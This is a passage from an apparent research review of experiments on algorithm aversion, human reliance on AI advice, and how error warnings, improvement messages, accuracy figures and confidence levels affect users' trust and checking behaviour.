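Later experiments suggest that many people do hold out for perfection. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. People were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when the outcome was less predictable. They preferred methods that seemed more likely to give a near-perfect answer and, other things being equal, methods whose performance varied more.

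Dietvorst and Bharti attribute these choices to diminishing sensitivity to error. People feel the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one more than an equal difference between two bad forecasts. A simple model sets the felt penalty for an error of size *e* at *e*^α, with α between 0 and 1, such as the square root of the error (α = ½).

An algorithm that forecasts when a supplier will deliver might always be 4 days off, while an experienced manager might be exactly right half the time and 9 days off the other half.

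| | Algorithm | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Size of error | Always 4 days | 0 or 9 days, equally often |
| Average error | 4 days | 4.5 days |
| Average felt penalty (square root of error) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average squared error | 16 | 40.5 |

The manager has the larger average error and a far larger squared error, which many statistical models are built to minimise. But a person whose displeasure grows with the square root of the error prefers the manager, because half of the manager's forecasts have no error and the 9-day misses don't feel much worse than the 4-day ones.

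The same curve explains why unpredictability reduces the appeal of good algorithms more than that of bad ones. An extra day of unavoidable error raises the felt penalty from 0 to 1 for a forecast that was perfect, but only from 3 to about 3.16 for one that was already 9 days off.

An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes the experiments that tested this. Participants did forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but greater uncertainty lowered its odds of a perfect forecast, as it would for anyone. As uncertainty rose, participants chose their own predictions more often, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. The belief that their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect influenced them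 more.

In a separate experiment with two models that performed equally well on average, participants would pay more to upgrade to the one with the better chance of being perfect, even though expected earnings were the same with either model.

A performance target can have a similar effect. Chicago Booth also reports a study in which people who believed an algorithm would outperform them still chose human forecasts after learning that it usually fell short of their goal. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the human. A notice about permanent errors could lead readers to make the same mistake if they want an assistant that never errs.

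### Being right or being less wrong

In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) later tested diminishing sensitivity on its own, without asking people to choose between a human and a machine. In four of the paper's 16 studies, about 250 people each saw a set of past outcomes and predicted the next one.

In one study, participants guessed how many of a flower's five petals were spotted. The average was 3.2, the median was 4, and the most common number was 5. A guess of 4 gives the smallest average error, but 68% of participants guessed within half a petal of 5. Under the formula above, 5 is the better guess only if α is below about 2/9. At that value, an error of five petals feels only 1.4 times as bad as an error of one, so these participants behaved as if the size of an error hardly mattered.

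Participants made similar predictions with other material. When asked how many stars the next buyer would give a USB charger, 63% predicted the most common rating, 5, although the average was 3.9. In a survey of how often office workers bought lunch, the most common answers were 0 and 5 days a week. About 61% of participants predicted one of these extremes, which meant they could be wrong by as much as five days.

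People don't seem to choose the most common outcome because of a misunderstanding, since those who were better with numbers were more likely to choose it in the two studies that measured numeracy. Participants in these four studies weren't paid for their predictions, because any payment rule would have favoured one kind of guess. But Dietvorst found in other studies that people also preferred predictive models built to be right often over models built to avoid large errors, and that this preference influenced their choices when money was at stake.

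The preference is sometimes reasonable. Someone who will miss a flight by arriving one minute late has no reason to care whether the forecast was wrong by one minute or twenty. The preference becomes harmful when losses grow with the size of the error, as they do for a firm that orders too much stock.

How diminishing sensitivity affects trust in an AI assistant depends a good deal on whether the assistant's errors vary in size. If a contract gives the firm 30 days to pay, an answer of 60 days is simply wrong. Suppose an assistant misreads 1 contract in 100 and a clerk misreads 3. The assistant is more likely to be right about any one contract, and it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 contracts without a mistake, against 5% for the clerk. A bookkeeper who knew these figures and chose by the chance of a perfect answer would pick the assistant, so diminishing sensitivity alone gives her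 no reason to abandon it. She would also need the belief Einhorn described, that a clerk who took enough care could get every contract right.

### A small amount of control

If people reject algorithms because they can't tolerate inevitable error, letting them correct some of it might make them more willing to use the algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that predicted how high school students would rank on a mathematics test. They told every participant that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, 288 people made 20 forecasts, with a bonus for accuracy. Among those who had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, only 32% chose the model's. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could completely overrule 10 of its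 20 forecasts.

A second study, with 816 people, varied how much adjustment was possible.

| Adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

A change of 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, yet allowing it increased use of the model almost as much as allowing a change of 10. People seem to have wanted some say in the result more than they wanted to remove the errors. In both studies, those who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it.

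In a third study, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts, learned how far off those forecasts had been, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group continued to use the model in some form. Among those who could adjust it in the first round, 30% were content to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. These results matter because people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found in the experiments that introduced the term "algorithm aversion".

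The adjustments contributed little. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, and people who left it alone were off by 18.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who chose to adjust it without limit were off by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves by 24.5. Greater use of a model also doesn't guarantee better results. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* includes a study in which people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. The option to overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts raised its use from 47% to 77%, but people given this option performed no better than those who could not change the forecasts, partly because they made such large changes.

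Control also appeals to people when the adviser is human. In a further experiment, the option to adjust forecasts raised the share of people who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. Both advisers had the same stated average error.

These experiments suggest that providers should let users adjust the outputs when telling them that errors are permanent. The bookkeeper may tolerate a fallible assistant more readily if she can edit its table of payment terms, but editing the table does not verify it. The participants in these studies had no second source to consult, so they adjusted by feel. The experiments show how to keep people from abandoning a system, but they offer no evidence that control makes people look harder at the outputs most likely to be wrong.

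### Unpredictable tasks and permanent faults

It is tempting to conclude from Dietvorst and Bharti's results that people will abandon an AI system once they learn that its errors can't be eliminated. That conclusion treats an unpredictable task as if it were a flawed system. A message about error can differ in where it places the cause and in whether the cause will last:

| | Cause lies in the outcome | Cause lies in the system |
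|---|---|---|
| Will last | "Fuel prices are unpredictable." | "This assistant will always misread some contracts." |
| Can be removed | "Nobody has yet recorded this supplier's fuel costs." | "This assistant has seen too few contracts like yours." |

The experiments on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty compare the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right cell. They change both the location of the cause and its permanence, so even a clear difference between the groups would not show which mattered. None of them tested the top-right cell, where the irreducible-error message belongs. Holstein and colleagues' data uncertainty wasn't strictly permanent, because by their definition extra variables can sometimes reduce it.

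Switching to a human doesn't help when the outcome itself is unpredictable, but it can be reasonable when the system is at fault, because a human or a rival system may not share the fault. We might therefore expect more users to leave when told that a system's faults are permanent than when told that the task is unpredictable. However, the tasks in Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments became harder as they became less predictable, so the algorithm gave fewer perfect answers. People who respond only to the present chance of a perfect answer would ignore a notice that errors are permanent, because it doesn't change that chance.

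The effect on checking could differ even more. The bookkeeper can look up a payment term, but not next year's fuel price. If she hears "some errors will always remain" and assumes that all the assistant's mistakes are inherently unpredictable, she may stop checking the contracts. This could plausibly lead to fatalistic overtrust, but these experiments could not have detected it because they gave participants nothing to check the advice against.

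Another gap is how expectations about the future affect trust. Dietvorst suggested to Chicago Booth that people may favour algorithms that learn because they can imagine such an algorithm becoming nearly perfect, even if its record so far is no better than that of a fixed one. He had not tested this. If he is right, telling people that an algorithm can improve would attract them by raising that hope, and telling them that its errors cannot be eliminated would put them off by removing it, even with the same error rate.

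Dietvorst and Bharti are more pessimistic about tasks that are unpredictable by nature. In remarks quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, they write that persuading people to use algorithms for such tasks is "not a case of waiting until technology improves". This is true of stock prices, where chance limits even the best algorithm, but not of questions about contracts or medicines, where the answer already exists and error rates have fallen a lot.

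No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to the irreducible-error, rarity and improvement messages. An experiment on sea-level forecasts told people about irreducible uncertainty, but the forecasters were climate scientists. A direct test with AI could give everyone the same assistant and the same stated error rate, say 5%, and vary only the next sentence. One group would read that the makers expect the rate to stay at 5%, another that they expect to eliminate the errors within a year, and a third would get no further sentence. Participants would then work through contracts and could open the originals with one click, though each check would take a little time. Half of each group could instead get questions about unpredictable outcomes, with no original to open, to test whether people respond to both kinds of error with the same resignation.

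## Experiments in which a system is shown or said to improve

Dietvorst suggested that people favour algorithms they expect to improve, but did not test this. Other researchers have tested it, some by showing people an algorithm whose errors shrank over time and others by telling people that the algorithm learns. None of them told people that the errors could not be eliminated, but their experiments show how much people's reliance on an algorithm depends on the prospect of improvement, which such a message would limit or remove.

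### Stable and temporary causes

Psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory holds that people react to a failure according to what they think caused it. Weiner described causes by their locus (inside or outside the person who failed), controllability (whether that person could have prevented the failure) and stability (whether the cause will last). *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair* (Tomlinson and Mayer, 2009) applies these dimensions to how one party regains another's trust after letting them down.

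The stability of an error's cause matters most for what people expect next. A courier who is late because he has flu will probably be on time next month, but one who can't read a map will be late again.

The same reasoning applies to the bookkeeper's assistant. Let *p* be its present error rate and *q* the share of its errors that she attributes to lasting causes. Once the temporary causes are gone, she expects an error rate of *p* × *q*. If *p* is 5%, she expects 5% when *q* is 1 and 1% when *q* is 0.2. "Some errors will always remain" implies only that *q* is above 0, and "errors are becoming fewer" suggests only that it is below 1. But a hurried reader may round *q* up to 1 after the first message and trust the assistant less, or round it down to 0 after the second and trust the assistant more.

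The other dimensions of trust complicate this prediction. People tend to blame someone less for a failure that nobody could have prevented, so telling the bookkeeper that the assistant's errors cannot be eliminated might lower her expectations of it but also make her less annoyed with its makers. A questionnaire that combined expectations and annoyance in one score could show no change.

Experiments on trust between people support the role of stability. Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais (2021), in *A cognitive process model of trust repair*, proposed that when an offender makes amends voluntarily, the victim sees the cause of the offence as less likely to recur, judges the offender fairer, and so trusts them more. Two experiments supported this sequence for extensive apologies, and there was also support for it for compensation and structural change. Of these, structural change is the closest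 to releasing a corrected version of an AI system.

The theory also implies that a message about permanence has no effect on someone who already puts *q* at 1, so the message's effect depends on what people assumed about algorithms beforehand.

### What people assume about algorithms

*Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, provides the best-known evidence on these assumptions. In three of its five studies, participants predicted how well business students had performed, using details from the students' applications. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, which were their own in four of the studies and another person's in the other. Before choosing, some saw the model's past forecasts alongside the true results, some saw the human's, some saw both and some saw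 neither.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even though the humans' forecasts had 15% to 29% more error for the students and 90% to 97% more for the states. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one.

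Part of this loss of confidence was justified. In the larger study of airline passengers, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. Those who had seen its forecasts lowered their estimate to about 15, which was still far too high. Every group in that study thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right, so the wish for a perfect answer, discussed in the previous section, doesn't explain their choices.

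In four of the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the model with the human on particular abilities, using a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Participants thought the human was better at learning from mistakes, with average ratings from 3.67 to 3.91, and at improving with practice, with averages from 3.63 to 3.85. They thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and at weighing information consistently. These questions were exploratory, and the paper doesn't test whether the beliefs caused people to reject the model.

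The participants had reason to doubt that the model could improve with practice, since it was a formula built from past data with no evident way to learn from its errors during the task. They had less reason to be confident in their own learning. In the study where everyone saw both sets of forecasts, the participants' average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles over 15 practice forecasts with feedback to 28.6 over the 10 paid forecasts that followed, but they still rated themselves better than the model at improving with practice.

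### An adviser that gets better

If people give up on algorithms because they assume algorithms can't learn, watching one learn should restore some of their reliance. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 452 people in the United States. Each participant played the manager of a call centre and estimated how many calls would arrive on a given day. They knew that an average day brought 5,000 calls, and they saw the date, recent sales, website traffic and whether a promotion was running. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth estimate that determined their bonus.

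In the ninth round, everyone made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The adviser was either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", and both gave the same forecasts. Some participants saw the adviser's forecast only in this round. Others had seen its forecast and the true number of calls in every practice round. For some of these participants, the adviser's error stayed at around 5.5%. For others, it fell from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth. The steady adviser's error in the eighth round was also 4.5%.

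The table shows the average weight of advice in the ninth round, as a percentage.

| What participants had seen | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier forecasts | 58.0 | 74.6 |
| Errors without improvement | 64.2 | 39.9 |
| Errors that became smaller | 54.9 | 63.6 |

People who had watched the algorithm err without improving gave its advice about half as much weight as people who had never seen it perform. When the algorithm improved, its advice regained most of that weight. Both differences were statistically significant. People relied no less on a human adviser who made the same errors, which fits the belief that people learn from mistakes and algorithms don't.

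The evidence that people judged the algorithm more harshly than the human is weaker. The gap between 64.2 and 39.9 was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.1), and the apparent preference for the algorithm among people who had seen neither perform was not significant. Berger and colleagues also kept weights below 0 and above 1, which occur when someone moves away from the advice or past it, and a few such extreme values can shift an average considerably.

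### Whether the trend justified more reliance

People relied more on the improving algorithm even though its average error in practice was higher, at 6.3% against 5.5% for the one that didn't improve.

But averages are a poor guide to an adviser that is changing. A rough benchmark shows how much the trend should have mattered. If a person's errors and the adviser's are independent and neither leans high or low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

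*e*² / (*e*² + *a*²)

where *e* is the typical size of the person's own error and *a* that of the adviser's. In a pretest, people working without advice were off by 5.5% on average. An adviser expected to be off by 5.5% therefore deserves a weight of 50%. One expected to repeat its latest error of 4.5% deserves 5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²), or about 60%.

On this benchmark, the trend justified giving the improving algorithm about 10 percentage points more weight than the steady one, but people gave it 24 points more. This was mostly because they gave the steady algorithm too little weight (39.9%). The 63.6% they gave the improving one was about right. People who had seen no forecasts seem the worst calibrated, since 74.6% would be too much weight for an adviser with an average error of 5.5%. The benchmark is only approximate, because the participants' own errors may have overlapped with the adviser's.

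Participants may have favoured the improving algorithm for its recent accuracy, without following the trend. Its forecasts were off by only 4.75% on average over the last four practice rounds, so someone who remembered only those rounds and had no theory about learning would also have favoured it. Making the eighth round identical ruled out an advantage from the last forecast, but not from the last few. In a separate pretest, people did notice that the improving advisers had learned more. However, Berger and colleagues did not report asking whether participants expected further improvement, the belief that attribution theory concerns.

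### Records and labels

Other studies gave people a summary of an algorithm's improvement, much as a provider would. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found across seven preregistered studies that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn reduced this aversion.

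Walsh, in *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives*, describes an experiment in which participants chose either a psychologist or an algorithm to evaluate someone's personality. With no further information, only 25% chose the algorithm. Another group learned that both had been right 60% of the time in the first three months, 70% by six months and 80% over the first year. In this group, 66% chose the algorithm.

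The change is large, but improvement may not account for all of it. The second group also learned that the algorithm was now right 80% of the time and was as good as a trained psychologist. People who had doubted that software could judge personality at all might have changed their minds even if its accuracy had been a steady 80%. To isolate the effect of the trend, the comparison group would need to see that steady record.

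A label is the closest match to an improvement message on a product. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 people had money at stake in a financial or health task. People used algorithms labelled as "learning" more than algorithms without the label, and use of the labelled algorithms also rose more once the accuracy of the advice had improved beyond a threshold. One explanation is that the label may lead people to see a run of good advice as a trend rather than luck. If so, a provider can't rely on the label alone, because users would also need to see the system do well.

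Improvement does not always make a system more attractive. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot and four experiments with 905 people in the UK. In three of the experiments, participants used a slider from 1 to 10 to rate how strongly they would recommend a human or an AI system for a job. Some candidates had performed well throughout, and others had started lower and reached the same level. The first experiment showed photographs of early and recent tattoos. The second used performance graphs for sales, logistics, law and tattoo design, and the last used both photographs and graphs for tattoos only.

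Milczarski and colleagues conclude that the preference for humans over AI shrinks when both improve. Pooled across the three experiments, it shrank by 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.28). For each kind of candidate, the table shows how much higher or lower people rated an improving one than a steady one, calculated from the published estimates.

| Experiment | AI system | Human |
|---|---|---|
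| Tattoo photographs | −0.95 | −1.29 |
| Graphs, four occupations | +0.88 | +0.19 |
| Tattoo photographs and graphs | +0.43 | −0.75 |

The second experiment was the only one in which the gap closed mainly because people liked the improving AI more. In the last one, the larger change was that they liked the improving human less. In the first, people preferred steady work from both the AI and the human, perhaps because they were looking at a bad tattoo. The bookkeeper might react the same way if a provider advertised its progress by showing her the contracts that last year's version misread.

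The remaining experiment concerns attribution theory. Fifty-two people saw graphs of good performance by humans and rated its source from 1 (innate talent) to 10 (learned skill). Ratings averaged 7.74 for improving performance and 5.45 for steady performance, so people do use the trend in a record to infer something about its cause. Milczarski and colleagues suggest that people see AI systems in a similar way, but they asked this question only about humans. All the paper's recommendations were hypothetical, and nobody had to rely on a candidate's work.

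### Promises after an error

A provider can also talk about improvement just after a failure. This is a form of trust repair, the term researchers use for anything a system does after a failure to win back trust. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on apologies by AI systems and lists twelve components of an apology, including "reform", a stated resolve to do better, and "demonstration", keeping to that resolve. Participants in the call-centre experiment saw a kind of demonstration without any promise, whereas a user who reads an apology in a chat window gets the promise first and has to wait for the demonstration.

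Promises and apologies have had mixed results. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert that found no consistent pattern in how trust repair works between people and robots. Harland and colleagues describe an early study in which an apology restored a robot's likeability more than its perceived intelligence.

*Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs* found something similar for unmanned ground vehicles, robots that steer themselves. In preliminary results, promises made after an error only marginally affected how trustworthy people found the vehicle overall. They restored its perceived benevolence (whether it means well) but not its perceived ability or integrity. This is reasonable, because a promise is evidence of good intentions but little evidence of ability, which matters most to someone who needs correct payment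 terms.

Attribution theory suggests that announcing a completed repair should restore more trust than promising one, because users are told that the cause of the error is already gone. In work on AI-assisted decisions, Pareek (2024) treats a "Model Update" message, which tells users that the underlying model has been upgraded, as a different strategy from a promise. However, when Zhang (2021) compared apologies, denials and silence after several kinds of robot failure, attribution theory explained only part of the differences in trust.

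Promises to improve also carry a risk, because the next error may break them. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, studied a robot that broke a promise during a competitive game and then tried to regain its human partner's trust. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, in *Robot Broken Promise?*, combined apologies with promises or warnings for a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its non-verbal signals. Neither situation is much like an AI system misreading a contract, but simple arithmetic shows how a broken promise of accuracy should affect a careful user's trust.

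Suppose the assistant misreads 20% of contracts that contain tables, and the provider announces a fix. The bookkeeper thinks there is an 80% chance that the fix has cut the rate to 1% and a 20% chance that it did nothing. She now expects an error rate of 4.8%. If the assistant misreads the very next table, the probability that the fix failed rises to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 83%

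and her expected error rate goes back up to about 17%. A single error has cancelled most of what the announcement gained, but she thinks no worse of the assistant's accuracy than she did before the announcement. If her trust ends up lower than it started, the likely reason is that she has stopped believing the provider. That would be more serious, because she would then also doubt its accuracy figures and its advice on which answers to check.

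A general claim that errors fall with each version carries the same risk, because a new version sometimes makes more errors than the last. A provider that has said some errors will always remain does not break a promise when another error appears, but users may not find the error any easier to forgive. A later section covers relevant experiments, in which people received explanations before any failure.

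### When a message rules improvement out

The participants behind the 39.9% figure in the call-centre experiment saw eight forecasts with no upward trend, but nobody told them that the software couldn't improve. They could still suppose that it needed more data, or that its makers would release a better version, so the figure doesn't show how much people would rely on a system with permanent errors.

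Telling participants that the errors were permanent could have lowered their reliance further by ruling out improvement. It could also have changed nothing, since people who already assume that algorithms don't learn would see one whose performance stays flat as permanently flawed without being told. The ratings in *Algorithm Aversion* support the second explanation, because participants in that study doubted the model's ability to learn before anyone had raised the subject.

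But those ratings are more than ten years old, and they concerned a statistical formula. People who use chatbots today have seen several new versions, most of them advertised as more accurate than the last. They probably expect more improvement than the participants in these experiments did, so a message that ruled out improvement would disappoint them more. An experiment from 2014 or 2020 may therefore underestimate how much such a message would affect trust now.

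A provider can also tell users both that a system has improved and that some of its errors cannot be eliminated. The improving algorithm's record in the call-centre experiment was consistent with both messages. Its error fell by 4.2 percentage points after the first round, then by 1.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Anyone watching closely could see that it was levelling off at a little under 4.5%, yet participants still gave its advice a weight of 63.6%. A notice saying that errors have fallen and that some will remain might preserve much of that reliance, though none of these studies explicitly told participants that some errors would remain.

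More reliance isn't always better, and these experiments gave people no second source for checking the advice. With the costs assumed in the first section, looking up a clause is worthwhile for the bookkeeper as long as more than 2.5% of the assistant's answers are wrong. If the error rate falls from 5% to 3% and she hears only that errors are becoming fewer, she may stop checking too early.

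## Experiments with general warnings and accuracy figures

Chatbot users probably see general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" more often than any other message about error. These warnings include nothing about whether the errors will last, so experiments on them can't show how the irreducible-error message would affect trust, but they do show how much a sentence about error can affect it. Fewer experiments have tested accuracy figures like those in rarity messages.

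### ChatGPT's own warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis per case. The student then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could switch to it. A randomly assigned group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. These students switched in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no warning.

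The paper's title claims more than this result supports. The odds of switching (the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) were 1.09 times as high with the warning, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If students switch in 15.3% of cases without a warning, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 8% to 32% with one, so the trial can't rule out that the warning halves or doubles the use of advice.

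The students also made little use of the advice, with an average weight of advice of 0.15, half the average in an earlier meta-analysis of advice experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. The same warning might have more effect on people who accept most of what a chatbot tells them. Because the cases were ambiguous, switching diagnoses was neither right nor wrong, so the trial couldn't show whether the warning helped anyone reject bad advice. The warning may have made students think, since 60% of the warned students who kept their diagnosis explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others who kept theirs (*p* = 0.059).

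### Right and wrong advice counted separately

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) distinguished overreliance from underreliance. In the experiment, 400 people answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered each question, saw advice from the AI model GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice was wrong about half the time. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify the information because the chatbot might not know the full context.

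The table shows how often people took the advice when it differed from their first answer. For the jars, "took" means they moved their answer more than halfway towards the advised number.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT: took right advice | 66% | 71% |
| LSAT: took wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Jars: took helpful advice | 80% | 74% |
| Jars: took harmful advice | 61% | 53% |

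On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer accepted wrong advice less often, but accepted right advice no less often. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 10 percentage points to 27, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. In the jar task, both rates fell by similar amounts, so the disclaimer made people more cautious about advice in general.

The LSAT result needs a replication before anyone relies on it. The ratio of the two acceptance rates rose significantly (*p* = 0.04), but neither rate changed significantly by itself, and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If the difference between the tasks is real, it may be because people can go back to an LSAT passage and test the argument against it, but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. A reminder to verify would then help only people who have something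 to verify against, such as the bookkeeper, who has the contracts.

Two other, more elaborate designs did no better. One highlighted the words that the model was least sure of, and the other withheld the final answer so that people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. On the LSAT questions, both designs reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed to under 40%, but the share of right advice they followed also seemed to fall, to 52% with highlighting and 58% with the answer withheld.

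Across all the groups, people's confidence in their LSAT answers rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer group was the only one in which people who took wrong advice gained less confidence than people who took right advice.

In a more natural test, set in a university course, Bo, Kumar and colleagues' *Disclosures & Disclaimers* gave 199 computer science students in Canada a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment on databases. For some students, every reply ended with a reminder to check it. The tutor handled one question badly, and students who revised their answers with its help lost 0.1 of a mark on average. Those who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark and the others lost 0.14 (*p* = 0.06). Students with reminders also changed slightly fewer answers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's conclusion that the reminders improved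 performance is therefore too firm.

Students who saw the reminders wrote longer messages (26 words on average against 22), so the reminders may have affected how they questioned the tutor. In their comments, students asked for citations and guarantees of accuracy rather than reminders. One wanted an assurance that any mistakes "are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A notice that errors will always remain implies that the user is responsible for them, so users like this student may resent it even if they follow it.

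### An AI with a consistent fault

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which participants played doctors deciding whether tissue samples showed a fictional disease. The answer depended only on whether a sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples, and participants could check each suggestion by looking at the sample. The AI was wrong on 10 samples, which all had the same mixture of cells, and right on the other 50. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

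The second experiment tested a general warning on 198 people. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. On the 10 misleading samples, the warned group made errors about 17% of the time and the unwarned group about 30%. The difference persisted after the AI was switched off, with error rates of about 14% and 28% on samples with the same mixture. People who had followed the AI's mistake had evidently learned to make it themselves, and the warning reduced this effect.

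The third experiment repeated the test with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows error rates on samples with the misleading mixture.

| | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | Warned, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 samples | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Later samples, AI off for everyone | 15% | 24% | 6% |

This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Both assisted groups did far worse than people working alone, who rarely misjudged these samples. The AI's correct advice on other samples didn't make up for this. Across all 60 samples, the assisted groups made errors about 6% of the time and the unassisted group about 3%.

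Vicente and Matute still see a benefit from the warning in the later samples, because the unwarned group's error rate (24%) was significantly different from that of people who had never used the AI (6%), while the warned group's (15%) was not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

By the rule in the first section, checking these samples was clearly worthwhile, since a check required only a second look at the picture and almost always revealed the error. In the third experiment, warned participants still followed the wrong suggestion about a third of the time. Either they didn't look carefully or they trusted the AI over what they saw. Warning people that errors are possible may do little about either problem.

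### Accuracy figures

Vicente and Matute's first experiment tested the kind of figure used in messages that say AI errors are rare. It divided 175 university students into three groups. On the misleading samples, students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong had an error rate of 13%. The rate was 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% for those who received no figure.

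The researchers conclude that providers should emphasise the error rate rather than the accuracy. The order of the results fits that advice, but students who read "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct". The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the students who received no figure, and it appeared in the later part of the AI-assisted phase. By then, students without a figure were following the AI more, while those who had read about its errors remained as careful as before.

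Vicente and Matute describe earlier studies with conflicting results on whether the framing of an accuracy figure matters. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that people used an automated aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) found no difference between the two framings, but people who received either figure trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations than people who received no figure.

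A provider that publishes an accuracy figure to reassure users might make them more careful instead. But these experiments all used an error rate of 20%, and people's reactions probably depend on whether the figure is better or worse than they assumed. The bookkeeper's notice that about 1 answer in 100 is wrong could well make her less careful if she had expected more errors. According to Vicente and Matute, who cite Yin and colleagues (2019) among others, people often regard 80% as high accuracy and consider a model above that level reliable.

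Users also judge an AI's accuracy from what they see. After the task, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true rate was 16.7%, which the researchers had rounded to 20% in the messages.

| What students had read | Average estimate of the AI's error rate | Errors on misleading samples |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 27% | 13% |
| "80% correct" | 35% | 20% |
| No figure | 22% | 29% |

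Students who received no figure gave the most accurate estimate but followed the most bad advice. Both figures seem to have led students to notice or remember more errors than there were, although the estimates in the "80% correct" group varied so widely that some students may have misread the question.

Knowing the average error rate didn't help the students much because the errors weren't spread evenly. As in Einhorn's guessing game, rejecting one suggestion in six at random would have led to more errors than following the AI every time. The students needed to know which mixture of cells the AI got wrong.

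### AI systems that misjudge their own accuracy

Some systems attach a confidence level to each answer, and these levels can be misleading. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when users learn this. Participants judged whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person made a choice, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for some people, 70% for others and 80% for the rest.

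In the first experiment, 126 people each used one of these three versions without further information. In the second, another 126 people read whether their AI was "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident" and received feedback on ten practice photographs. The table compares the two experiments for the overconfident AI. Li and colleagues use "misuse" for adopting wrong advice and "disuse" for rejecting right advice.

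| | No information | Description and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the AI was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
| Misuse rate | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate | 73% | 80% |
| Average trust in the AI's predictions | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Gain in accuracy from using the AI | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who knew about the overconfidence followed less of the AI's bad advice but rejected more of its good advice, and their overall gain from the AI hardly changed. They had good reason to discount its confidence levels, but they also lost trust in its predictions, which were as accurate as before.

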